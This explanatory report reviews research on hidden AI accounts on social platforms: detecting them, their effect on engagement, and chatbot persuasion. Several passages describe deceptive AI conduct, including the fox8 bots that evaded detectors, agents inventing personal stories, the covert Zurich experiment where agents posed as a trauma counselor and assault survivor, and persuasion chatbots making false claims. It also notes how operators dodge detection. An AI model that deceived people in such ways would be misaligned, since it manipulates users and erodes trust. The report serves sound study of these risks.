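The limit on detection rises quickly with the number of posts. As a simplified case, suppose a stylistic habit appears in 60% of AI posts and 40% of human posts, and a detector uses nothing else. For one post, the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human posts is 0.2 and the upper limit on AUROC is 0.68, though a detector with only this clue reaches just 0.60. For 20 independent posts from one account, TV is about 0.63 and the limit rises to 0.93. With 100 posts, the limit is about 0.999.

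The argument that a detector becomes more accurate as it reads more of an account's posts assumes that the posts are independent. Real posts are not, since an account may stay on one subject or mix its owner's writing with a model's. The argument also assumes that each person's posts are random draws from all human writing, but some people's ordinary style resembles AI text. Reading 100 of their posts only makes the detector more confident in its mistake.

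### Whole accounts, and the fox8 botnet

The best-known real-world test of account-level detection involved fox8, a network of more than a thousand Twitter bots that used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency scams. Researchers at Indiana University found it in mid-2023. Filippo Menczer, one of the researchers, wrote in a February 2026 article carried by Stuff that the bots held realistic discussions with each other and with people, which led the recommender to show their posts more widely. Botometer, the group's own bot detector, could not distinguish the bots from human accounts, and detectors of AI text also failed.

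The operators of the fox8 network carelessly let some of its accounts post ChatGPT's refusals, which included the words "As an AI language model", and a search for phrases of that kind exposed the network. Menczer believes that many similar networks remain undetected, because better programmers would filter such posts out.

Trokhymovych and colleagues, a team that includes Menczer, later tested their classifiers on the fox8 accounts. The AUROC was only about 0.72 on single posts. Averaging the scores of 20 posts from each account raised it to roughly 0.97, and one classifier reached 0.989 using all of an account's posts. This supports Chakraborty and colleagues' argument, but the test was easy because the bots ran on 2023 models and were in the dataset because they had exposed themselves. Trokhymovych and colleagues expect today's bots to be harder to detect.

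Other account classifiers ignore the writing and look at account history, such as age, follower counts and posting rate. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared the two approaches on 2,432 hand-labelled Twitter accounts. Account history alone gave an AUROC of 0.977, against 0.830 for text features. When Katyal rewrote the bots' posts to look more human, the text classifier got worse and the history classifier barely changed. An operator can improve an account's prose in seconds but can't quickly get five years of history without taking over an old account.

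The high score probably overstates how well the method detects bots. In this dataset, 46% of the human accounts had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots. The data dates from years when verification mostly marked well-known people, so the classifier was partly separating bots from celebrities. Katyal acknowledges that the test doesn't cover operators who let accounts age or use stolen ones. La Gatta and colleagues report that other account detectors disagree with each other on the same data.

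### Coordination between accounts

An operator may run hundreds of accounts that each post rarely and look normal. Coordination detection looks for links between such accounts. The simplest sign is identical text posted at nearly the same time, as in the Ukrainian and Bulgarian network that Meta removed. Because LLMs make it easy to vary the text, Menczer's laboratory looks for patterns in the accounts' timing, their movement through the network and how their stories develop. Accounts with a shared goal may show these patterns even when every post is different.

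Menczer gives no error rates for these methods, and such rates would be hard to establish because the only known networks are the ones somebody caught. People also coordinate openly and legitimately. Fans of a band or members of a union, for example, may post the same message within minutes. The method shows that accounts act together, but an investigator still has to find out whether one person controls them. Even so, this method best fits an AI swarm, because the operator needs the accounts to push in the same direction.

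### Human-verification puzzles

CAPTCHAs, or verification puzzles, test the visitor instead of the content, using a task that is easy for people and hard for software, such as picking out the pictures that contain traffic lights. They are little use once software does the task as well as people. Researchers at ETH Zurich reported in 2024 that image-recognition software had solved every Google picture puzzle they gave it, and models have improved a great deal since.

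A puzzle also checks for a person only at the moment someone solves it. People can open an account, pass the test themselves and connect an agent the next day. Personhood credentials, which prove that the holder is a real person, could replace the puzzle, but they would leave the same problem. Puzzles still slow down crude bulk registration, and that may be the main reason to keep them.

### Why a good detector can flag mostly people

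Suppose 5% of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are agents, and its detector catches 90% of agents but wrongly flags 1% of people. The detector would flag 45,000 of the 50,000 agents and 9,500 of the 950,000 people, so about one in six flagged accounts would belong to a person.

If only 0.5% of accounts are agents, the same detector flags 4,500 agents and 9,950 people, so about 69% of the flagged accounts belong to people. That share is higher because there are far fewer agents to find and slightly more people to flag by mistake.

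Published accuracy figures don't show how often a detector's flags would be wrong where bots are rare, because test sets usually contain many bots. In Katyal's data, 43% of the accounts were bots, and 93% of the accounts that the history classifier flagged were bots. The results imply that it also flagged about 5% of the human accounts. With the same error rates on a platform where 5% of accounts are bots, slightly more than half of the accounts it flagged would be human.

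A lower false positive rate helps considerably. At one error per 10,000 people, close to what the best text detectors achieve on long documents, the platform with 0.5% agents would correctly flag 4,500 agents and wrongly flag about 100 people. It is much less certain that any detector achieves that rate on short, informal posts. The correction formula used earlier for estimates of AI text can fix a platform's total count, but the platform can't use it to identify which flagged accounts belong to people.

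### Who gets flagged by mistake

AI-text detectors wrongly flag some groups' writing more often than others'. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from comparable general forums. The detector flagged shorter posts more often, and posts from the autism forums were shorter, so the researchers repeated the test with every post cut to 300 words. The gap remained, at 1.7% against 1.2%.

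The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about five extra flags per thousand posts. Forum membership is a rough stand-in for autism, and some of the posts date from after 2020, so a few could be AI-written. The largest limitation is the detector, which OpenAI built to recognise GPT-2. The study is fair evidence that a detector can be biased against autistic writers, but it doesn't show whether current detectors are.

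Chambers and Kelley also describe earlier findings on other groups. Several detectors flagged non-native English writers more often, although the detection company Turnitin said that in its own product the difference appeared only in texts under 300 words. Even if Turnitin is right, the difference would still affect most forum posts, which are shorter than that. In a 2023 survey, 10% of US teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork, and Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Some of those accusations may have come from teachers' guesses rather than from software.

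The false positive rate depends on the kind of text as well as the writer. In Janga and Zhan's tests, one detector using a single threshold for 50-token texts flagged 13.2% of human passages from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from news stories. The rate also depends on which labels a platform acts on. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled human essays "AI", but GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted low-confidence verdicts. A platform that wants to catch lightly disguised agents will be tempted to do the same.

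Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their models to ban accounts automatically, and that a person should review any penalty. Review helps most when the reviewer can see evidence beyond the post, such as login records, because people judging by text alone do little better than chance.

### What outsiders can no longer check

Researchers found the fox8 network shortly before X ended free academic access to its data. Menczer writes that researchers no longer have the platform data they would need to detect this kind of manipulation, and that the US government has also cut funding for the research. The stronger detection methods need account histories and the timing of posts across thousands of accounts. Without that data, outsiders can only examine single posts, where detection is weakest.

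Researchers can still build good detectors from old or hand-collected data, but they can't easily find out how those detectors perform on the agents active now. Trokhymovych and colleagues trained their 2026 classifiers on Reddit posts from 2018 or earlier and on Telegram chats that they exported by hand. Katyal could not get the labels for a newer Twitter dataset in time, and scored 100 of its accounts without knowing which were bots.

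Platforms do publish some of what they find. In July 2026, X posted live updates for 24 hours about its campaign against chatbot spam (Montti, 2026, *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*). The updates gave some insight into how the spam changes and how X responds, but they could not show how well the campaign worked, because a company can count the accounts it removes but not the agents it misses. To estimate how many it misses, X would have to thoroughly investigate a random sample of accounts, much as Twitter once did for its investor reports, and compare the results with its detector's classifications. Outside researchers could do the same only if X shared the data.

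## What do AI participants do to conversation and engagement?

AI participants usually raise the number of reactions that posts receive. Their effect on how people talk to one another is much less consistent and depends on what the AI does in the discussion.

Engagement and conversation need separate measures because one can rise without the other. One LinkedIn post that Wu and colleagues collected offers advice on making money to anyone who comments "TRUST". If a hundred readers do so, the post gains a hundred comments without any conversation. Researchers measure conversation by how often people answer each other, how varied their posts are and how readers rate those posts.

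### Rule-based bots on Reddit

The largest study, Safadi, Lalor and Berente's *The Effect of Bots on Human Interaction in Online Communities*, analysed almost 70 million Reddit posts from 2005 to 2019 and mapped who replied to whom as bots became more active. It covers the years before LLMs, so it is useful mainly as history. Some of the bots posted content when triggered, such as WikiTextBot, which replied to any post that linked to Wikipedia with a summary of the linked page (Terry College of Business, *More chatter and less connection*). Other bots enforced community rules, for instance by deleting posts.

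As content bots became more active, people replied to a wider range of others, but pairs of people answered each other less often. Lalor attributes this to bots often replying where a second person might have started a longer exchange. Where rule-enforcing bots were active, replies were less concentrated on well-connected members, probably because communities relied less on their leading members to agree on and uphold rules.

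The study was observational, and a growing community may attract both more bots and more strangers. The result also depends on the measure. In an earlier version of the paper, Safadi and colleagues reported that content bots increased the depth of discourse. Both results could hold if threads grew longer while any two people in them exchanged fewer messages. Unlike an LLM, WikiTextBot could not answer follow-up questions.

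### Comments and awards from a bot

Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, runs an openly automated account called CommentRobot, which uses an LLM to comment on people's posts, often uninvited. Its comments range from heartwarming to harsh, according to *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025), and users joke that it replies at random.

In *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?*, Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov studied more than 106,000 posts by 64,000 users from January 2024. Posts that a social bot commented on got 23% more comments and 11% more likes, according to *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher. The new comments often came from people talking to each other rather than to the bot, which suggests that the bot started some real conversation.

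The bot tended to choose less active users, so simply comparing posts with and without its comments would be misleading. The researchers adjusted for this statistically and ran an experiment with 348 active Weibo users. Gies College of Business' *Platforms launch chatbots to help users 'socialize', but do they work?* (2025) describes how they randomly gave posts a comment from a person, a comment from the bot or no comment. Both kinds of comment raised later engagement, with no significant difference between them. An experiment of that size could easily miss a modest difference, but it supports the claim that the bot's comments cause some of the extra engagement.

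The benefit was limited to individual posts. People who received a bot comment later wrote more posts involving the bot, but they did not post more overall. Gao also thinks Weibo targets the wrong people, because active users and their followers responded more strongly than the quiet users it favoured.

Attention from a bot may have an effect only if it is relevant. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested simple awards on Reddit between April 2025 and January 2026. They randomly assigned 2,442 recent posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users in 12 general-interest communities to nine groups. One group received nothing. The others received a badge worth $1, either from an account that looked like a person's or from one that announced "I'm a bot, beep boop". The badge came with a message that praised the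 recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the post had won a lottery.

The awards did not make people write more over the next 12 hours. Those who won the bot's lottery wrote less than the group that received nothing, with a p-value of 0.009 for total words. This result is weak because the researchers planned to correct for multiple comparisons but reported uncorrected p-values. Even counting only the eight comparisons with the no-award group, the planned method would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/8, or about 0.006. The lack of any increase is also uncertain, because an earlier experiment with anonymous awards and a sample about three times as large found that awards increased activity, though Reddit has since redesigned its award system.

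In Oda and colleagues' experiment, recipients were clearly more willing to answer an account that looked human. Many sent it a private message, usually a friendly thank-you, while replies to the bot were too rare for the researchers to compare its four messages. The researchers ran both accounts, so the gap reflects only what recipients believed. An undisclosed agent would presumably get the friendlier treatment too. But the bot sent fixed messages, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that can hold a conversation.

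### Agents and summaries inside a discussion

*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) is the closest test of agents as ordinary participants. The researchers assigned 221 students to nine threads that stayed open for four days. Three threads contained only people, three had people and generic AI agents, and three had people and agents that each played a character. The students told stories about uncontroversial subjects such as Thanksgiving and football.

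| Measure | People only | With generic agents | With character agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posters who got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Comments per student | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Students who posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| Replies to other students, per student | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Replies to the AI, per student | none possible | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Similarity between students' posts | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
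| "Felt heard", from 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

The largest and least surprising effect was the drop in unanswered posts, since the agents replied to about two-thirds of the students. Students did not write noticeably more as a result. Chakraborty and colleagues observed that people who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again, and that nobody in the human-only threads got a reply that quickly. But the share of people who posted a second time was nearly the same in all three conditions, so the quick replies may mostly have reached people who would have posted again anyway.

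In the threads with generic agents, students replied to each other about a quarter less often than in the human-only threads, and nearly half of their replies went to the AI. The agents with characters did not displace conversation between students in this way, but they were more deceptive. They used first-person language in 94% of their comments and told invented personal stories.

Students' own posts also became more varied when agents took part. The similarity score compares the meaning of posts, and a lower score means they are more varied. With only three threads per condition, one thread that drifted to films could account for much of the difference. The score also excludes the agents' comments, which made up about a third of the posts in the mixed threads. In the researchers' separate simulations, based on 120 Reddit discussions, comments from generic agents had a similarity of 0.54,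 compared with 0.23 for comments from real people. The agents were also less toxic and more positive than people. Readers of a mixed thread may therefore see more varied comments from people alongside fairly uniform ones from agents.

Heseltine and colleagues tested AI summaries in two preregistered experiments. The summaries improved comments but reduced engagement, and they did not systematically increase toxicity or negative emotion. Engagement may have dropped because people who had read the summary saw less reason to read the thread.

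Those summaries led people to write comments closer to the summaries' wording, but the agents in the student experiment seem to have widened the range of topics. This is probably because everyone in a thread sees the same summary, while an agent writes a different reply to each person. For example, an agent that asks a student whether the dog left any of the Thanksgiving dinner invites a story only that student can tell.

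### What authors gain from AI on LinkedIn

Hidden AI use in people's own posts is much more common than agents in student discussions. The LinkedIn study by Wu and colleagues is the largest to test whether it increases engagement. The EditLens detector sorted the 995,629 posts into classes and gave each one a score from 0 (human-written) to 1 (AI-generated). The researchers compared posts by the same author so that they weren't comparing popular authors with obscure ones. This was possible for 559,149 posts by 106,968 of the 420,288 authors.

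A 0.1 increase in the AI score was associated with 1.5% more engagement and 1.9% more comments. The median post had 76 reactions and comments, so the typical gain was about one more reaction or comment. The model implies a gain of about 16% across the full scale from 0 to 1, although most posts score near the middle.

Three features account for nearly all of this 1.5% gain in engagement. Length accounts for 60% of it. A 0.1 rise in the AI score went with posts that were 3.0% longer, and that extra length went with about 0.9% more engagement. Links account for another 34%, because posts with links received 17% less engagement and posts with higher AI scores contained fewer links. Requests for engagement account for about 5%. Posts that asked for comments received roughly 60% more of them, but only 3.1% of posts did so. Controlling for all ten measured features removed 92% of the association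 between AI score and engagement, and 72% of the association between AI score and comments.

The study shows a correlation, and explaining some of it by features like length doesn't show that it is causal. Someone announcing a new job, for example, might write a longer post than usual and ask a chatbot to polish it because the post matters. That post would have attracted more congratulations than an ordinary one even without the chatbot, and its length would be a reason for using AI rather than a result of it. Part of the link between AI and length could also come from the detector, EditLens, if it scores longer texts differently regardless of who wrote them, as some detectors do.

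Wu and colleagues also followed 44,936 authors over time. Those whose AI scores rose by at least 0.1 between the first and second half of their posting history gained 5.6% in engagement, while those whose scores fell by at least 0.1 lost 6.4%. This is weak evidence of what happens when people adopt AI, because much of the change in scores could be ordinary variation between posts. The median author had only seven posts, and the two groups changed in almost exactly opposite ways, with 6,616 authors going from an average of 0.41 to 0.58 and 6,314 going from 0.58 to 0.41. The result therefore adds little to the comparison of posts by the same author.

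Authors who relied more on AI in general did not get more engagement overall. Among authors with similar follower counts, those with an average score 0.1 higher got about 1.4% less engagement but 13% more comments. These authors might be less interesting to begin with, or have audiences that comment a lot. The counts also include comments from bots, which may account for some of the difference.

### How readers respond to an AI label

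Most people who reacted to the LinkedIn posts saw no label telling them that a model had helped. Readers tend to respond less favourably when they do see one. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026), in *Made with AI*, studied TikTok after it introduced a rule on disclosing AI-generated content. Their sample was 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* reports that labelled posts received 7% to 8% fewer likes than comparable unlabelled posts.

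Creators who disclose AI use could differ from those who don't, so the TikTok figures alone cannot prove that the label caused the drop. But Carney and colleagues also found lower engagement in eight preregistered experiments. People engaged less because they felt less personally connected to the creator, not because they thought the content was worse. They felt less connected partly because they thought the creator had made less effort, and engagement fell less when the disclosure conveyed more effort.

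The experiments that Wu and colleagues review mostly suggest that AI labels make people judge writing less favorably. People rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, even when the headline was true or a person had written it. In other experiments, readers who did not know who had written a text preferred the AI's version to a person's. But Sherlock Communications notes that in some studies people noticed a label and engaged just as much.

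Weibo's bot was openly automated and still raised engagement, but the extra likes went to the person whose post it had commented on. A label seems to matter more when it is on the content readers are asked to like. This gives LinkedIn authors a reason to use AI without disclosing it, which labelling rules would have to overcome.

### Whether authors gain at everyone's expense

Even if using AI raises an author's engagement, it may not increase engagement overall. Suppose 1,000 authors share an audience that gives out 100,000 reactions a day, however many posts there are. Each author gets 100. If one of them uses AI to write posts that attract 10% more reactions, that author gets about 110, and each of the others loses about a hundredth of a reaction. If all 1,000 do the same, each gets 100 again and the audience has longer posts to read, but no author would gain by being the only one to stop.

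Real audiences don't have a fixed number of reactions to give, and LinkedIn's users might well react more if posts became better. Comparing posts by the same author can't show whether this happens, because it measures who gets the reactions, not how many there are in total. Wu and colleagues say only that AI might be degrading the platform while helping the people who post there, and they did not measure whether it was.

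The most direct test of that second possibility is an experiment with AI writing tools. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into groups of five for three ten-minute discussions on cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI. The others had one of four tools built on GPT-4o: a chat assistant, conversation starters, feedback on drafts, or ready-made replies.

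All four tools led people to write longer comments. Comments averaged 28.6 words with the chat assistant, compared with 18.8 without AI. Most participants said they would use such tools on a real platform. But they were less satisfied as readers. Dislikes rose with every tool, and participants who had the chat assistant or the conversation ideas rated other people's comments as less informative and of lower quality. However, the conversation ideas spread participation more evenly within groups.

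This is fairly good evidence that writers can gain while readers lose, but the loss was modest. Participants rated the replies to their own comments from 1 to 5. After adjustment for demographics, only the conversation ideas clearly lowered these ratings, by about 0.3 points. Ratings were about 0.2 points lower with the chat assistant, which could be chance, and the other two tools made no clear difference. The 680 participants formed only 136 groups, about 27 per condition, and ratings from five people in the same discussion are not independent.

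Suspicion may explain part of the loss. Participants with an AI tool marked others as AI users in around 40% of their ratings, compared with 14% in the groups without AI. Someone who has just used a chatbot to write a comment will wonder whether others did too. Since people rate identical text lower when they think a machine wrote it, the comments could have seemed worse even if they were not. The difference may not matter much to a platform, because readers who distrust every post are worse off even if the writing is as good as before. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a better one might write less generic comments without reducing the suspicion.

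The other experiments don't show a general decline. Summaries improved comments, and fewer people went unanswered when agents took part, although the generic agents also took some replies away from other students. Wu and colleagues cite a June 2026 Gartner survey in which 49% of US consumers said generative AI had lowered content quality. The survey measures opinion, and the same people might have complained about online content before chatbots.

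All the experiments on conversation lasted four days or less, or took place on simulated platforms. Any decline caused by the incentive would take longer to appear, because authors need time to copy what works and dissatisfied readers need time to leave. A platform could test for it by allowing AI writing tools in some randomly chosen communities and not in others, then comparing over a year how often people answered each other and how many stayed. It would need to assign the tools to whole communities rather than to individual authors, because authors without the tools would otherwise still compete for readers with authors who had them.

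## Can an AI participant change what people think?

In experiments, a conversation of a few minutes with a chatbot typically moves people's opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, and part of the change remains a month later. Researchers know much less about the effect of agents in ordinary threads, where people aren't paid to read. Researchers ran the best-known experiment of that kind on Reddit without the participants' consent and never published it.

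Engagement is a poor measure of persuasion, because people often like or answer posts that leave their views unchanged. Experimenters instead ask people for their opinion, show a persuasive message to some of them, chosen at random, and then ask everyone again. They estimate the message's effect by comparing how much opinions changed, on average, among those who saw it and those who didn't.

### Paid conversations about political issues

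The largest set of experiments comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They recruited 76,977 UK adults, who rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 and then talked to one of 19 LLMs instructed to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 issues. Conversations could run from two to ten turns. Participants were paid the same if they stopped after two, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

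Talking with GPT-4.5 shifted people's views by 10.5 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Reading a 200-word message written by the same model shifted views by 6.9 points. On a forum, arguing with an agent is something like having the conversation, while reading the thread is something like reading the message. One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original change.

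Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, had a large effect on persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, while a tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training added only an estimated 1.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn and trained a second model to choose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to open models, and an open model that can run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator could run such a model privately, without a large company's safeguards.

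Personal information helped surprisingly little. Models that knew a participant's initial views or demographic details were only about 0.4 points more persuasive on average.

Telling the model to use facts and evidence was the most effective instruction. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some psychological techniques, including appeals to the participant's own moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

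Chatbots that made more claims also made more false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI fact-checker, which they validated against professionals, to rate 466,769 claims, and it judged 81% of them accurate. But only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed, but that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

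The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make information up, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which is too little to settle the question. The false claims may appear because a model that has to make more than 20 claims in one conversation runs out of good ones.

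### Voters and candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, describes experiments in which chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants marked their preference on a scale from one candidate (0) to the other (100) before and after the conversation. The researchers ran a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs.

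| Experiment | Participants | Gap between people whose AIs argued for opposite sides | Gap when the AI had to avoid facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | 2,306 | 2.9 points | not tested |
| Canadian election | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Polish election | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Massachusetts ballot question | 193 without a strong initial view | 22.7 points | not tested |

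These gaps include movement in both directions, so if the AIs for the two sides were equally persuasive, each moved people by about half the gap, or roughly 1.4 points in the United States and 5 points in Canada and Poland. Changes in voting intentions are consistent with this. The share of US participants who planned to vote for Kamala Harris rose by 2.1 points after conversations with an AI that supported her, and the equivalent rise for Donald Trump was 1.4 points.

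That is still more than most campaigning achieves. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the US effect was not huge but substantially bigger than the effect of ordinary campaign ads. If half the gap is the right figure, the advantage over ads is fairly slim.

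The Massachusetts result was much larger, perhaps because most voters had heard years of argument about Trump and very little about psychedelics. If so, the hidden commercial accounts described earlier may persuade people more easily than the political ones, though none of these experiments tested products. Someone buying a first set of brake pads, for example, probably has no firm opinion to overcome.

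Lin and colleagues, like Hackenburg and colleagues, found that the chatbots persuaded people largely through facts. Removing facts cut the effect by more than half in Canada and by more than three-quarters in Poland, while removing personal information in Poland made no significant difference. Accuracy was again a problem. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that AIs arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in twelve other models they tested on the US election.

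Vargiu and Nai write that about one-third of the effect persisted after a month. Lin and colleagues calculated this figure by checking whether people whose answers changed during the conversation still gave changed answers later. This method can suggest a lasting effect even if the conversation did nothing, because people rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice, so a second answer helps to predict a third. Directly comparing people assigned to opposite AIs is more reliable, and by that measure about a quarter of the original gap remained, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

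The UK follow-up and *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) provide better evidence that effects last. In the second study, a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that US state colleges charge residents. Five weeks later, more than half of the original change in participants' attitudes remained.

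### True and false beliefs

Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that a conversation with an AI about a conspiracy theory people believed reduced their belief in it by about 20% on average, and that the reduction lasted at least two months.

Talking to an AI can also reduce belief in conspiracy theories in the days after a major event, when people have had little time to check what happened. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports experiments with 472 people who held conspiratorial views about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump and 1,042 who held such views about the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Those who discussed the event with an AI believed the theories less afterwards than people who talked to an AI about something else or read a fact sheet. One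 to two months later, they also believed other conspiracy theories less in some analyses but not in others, so that wider effect is uncertain.

An AI can also strengthen people's belief in conspiracies. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, conclude that people are not inherently less susceptible to an AI that misleads than to one that informs. But debunking caused more large changes of belief than promoting conspiracies did, and later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to try. These safeguards protect people who use a mainstream chatbot, but they do little for someone who meets a hidden AI account, because its operator chooses the model and writes the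 instructions.

Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write mock social media posts. Debunking had a large positive effect on these posts, while promoting a conspiracy theory had little effect. People may therefore be slower to spread a false belief they got from an AI than to drop one it corrected. However, these were mock posts, and real users can share a link without writing anything.

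### Whether it matters that people know

AI labels reduced engagement on TikTok, but they seem to make little difference to persuasion. In the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was a person. The effects were the same to two decimal places on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.03. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the conversations reduced these beliefs even when people thought the AI was human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots succeed despite seeming like AI, which suggests that passing as a person could help a little.

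What people know about an AI's purpose may matter more. A Nature Asia press release says that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the study's supplement, the researchers told participants in the US experiment that the AI was neutral, and revealed its real instructions only in the debriefing. People might argue harder against a chatbot that they know is campaigning. An undisclosed agent hides both its purpose and the fact that it is an AI, so the US experiment is closer to that case than the press release implies.

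An agent that passes as a person can also claim experiences it never had, and that happened in the Reddit experiment.

### The covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView

On the Reddit community r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to The Decoder, posters can award a "delta" to an argument that changed their view or significantly challenged it.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView. They used dozens of accounts (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*), and a human reviewed the comments before they were posted. The Decoder reports that the 1,783 comments received 137 deltas, which users award to comments that change their view, or about one for every 13 comments.

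*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the system generated 16 candidate replies to each post. A model judged them in a tournament, and the system posted the winner after a random delay. Some comments were generic. Others were tailored to the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which other models had guessed from the person's posting history. A third group came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas.

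404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes bots that posed as a trauma counselor, a sexual assault survivor, and a Black man critical of the Black Lives Matter movement.

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the community about it on 26 April. Nobody had consented to take part, and the forum's rules prohibit undisclosed automation. Reddit banned the accounts and made formal legal demands. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral ...". The university stood by its approval of the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), but the principal investigator received a warning. The researchers' draft was taken offline, and they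 never published the study.

That draft rated the AI comments as three to six times more persuasive than human ones, according to Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit*. The ratio depends heavily on which human comments are included. Suppose that out of every 100 human comments, 10 are careful arguments that earn a delta 20% of the time, and 90 are quick remarks that earn one 1% of the time. The average is 2.9%. AI comments that earn deltas 9% of the time would be about three times as persuasive as the average human comment, but less than half as persuasive as the careful ones. The AI's comments were all of the careful kind, with a median length of 226 words, and each had been chosen over 15 alternatives.

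Human commenters also chose which threads to join and when to reply, so they may have faced different posters than the AI did. A fair test would have randomly assigned similar posts to an AI or to a person who had agreed to write a serious reply.

A delta is a public gesture from someone who asked to have their views challenged, in a community that exists to reward good arguments, so it doesn't measure opinion the way a survey does. The researchers could not follow up to see whether the new views lasted, and some of the posters may themselves have been bots. It is also unclear from the deltas whether posters were persuaded by an argument's reasoning or by the belief that the writer was a trauma counselor.

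The experiment still shows that 2024 models could take part in a moderated debate for four months under false identities, and that many posters publicly credited them with a good argument. Studies of paid survey participants can't provide that kind of evidence.

In June 2026, Jaidka and Ahmed published an analysis of the 1,532 comments, from 33 accounts, that moderators had released. They classified the comments with a Llama model and checked samples by hand.

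| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreeing with or correcting the poster | 93.3% |
| Citing an outside source, such as a law or a report | 74.8% |
| Conceding a point or partly agreeing | 72.6% |
| Claiming authority from personal experience | 64.7% |
| Referring to the poster's identity | 46.1% |
| Claiming an identity of its own | 42.9% |

The figure for references to the poster's identity is probably too high. The definition requires a reference to the person being answered, but one published example is a comment that mentions "teenagers" only in general. Claims of personal experience are more clear-cut, because an AI has no personal life.

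Jaidka and Ahmed say that the agents cited outside sources and claimed experience far more often than people on the forum do. Their figures for people come from earlier studies of other threads, and they acknowledge that a comparison within the same threads is still needed. They also didn't test which tactics earned deltas, and the released data doesn't show which model wrote a comment or whether the comment was tailored. The analysis is good evidence of how covert agents argued, but it doesn't show what persuaded people.

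### Why effects on real platforms are probably smaller

Russia's campaign on Twitter before the 2016 US election is the best-known case in which researchers could compare what people saw with what they later thought. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (Nature Communications, 2023) linked Americans' survey answers to the accounts they followed. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts, and they found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

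A campaign wastes most of its effort when a few users account for most of the views of its posts. If 100,000 users see the posts a million times in total, and the most exposed 1,000 see 700 posts each, the other 99,000 see about three each. In 2016 the most exposed users were mainly strong Republicans, who needed little persuasion to vote for Trump.

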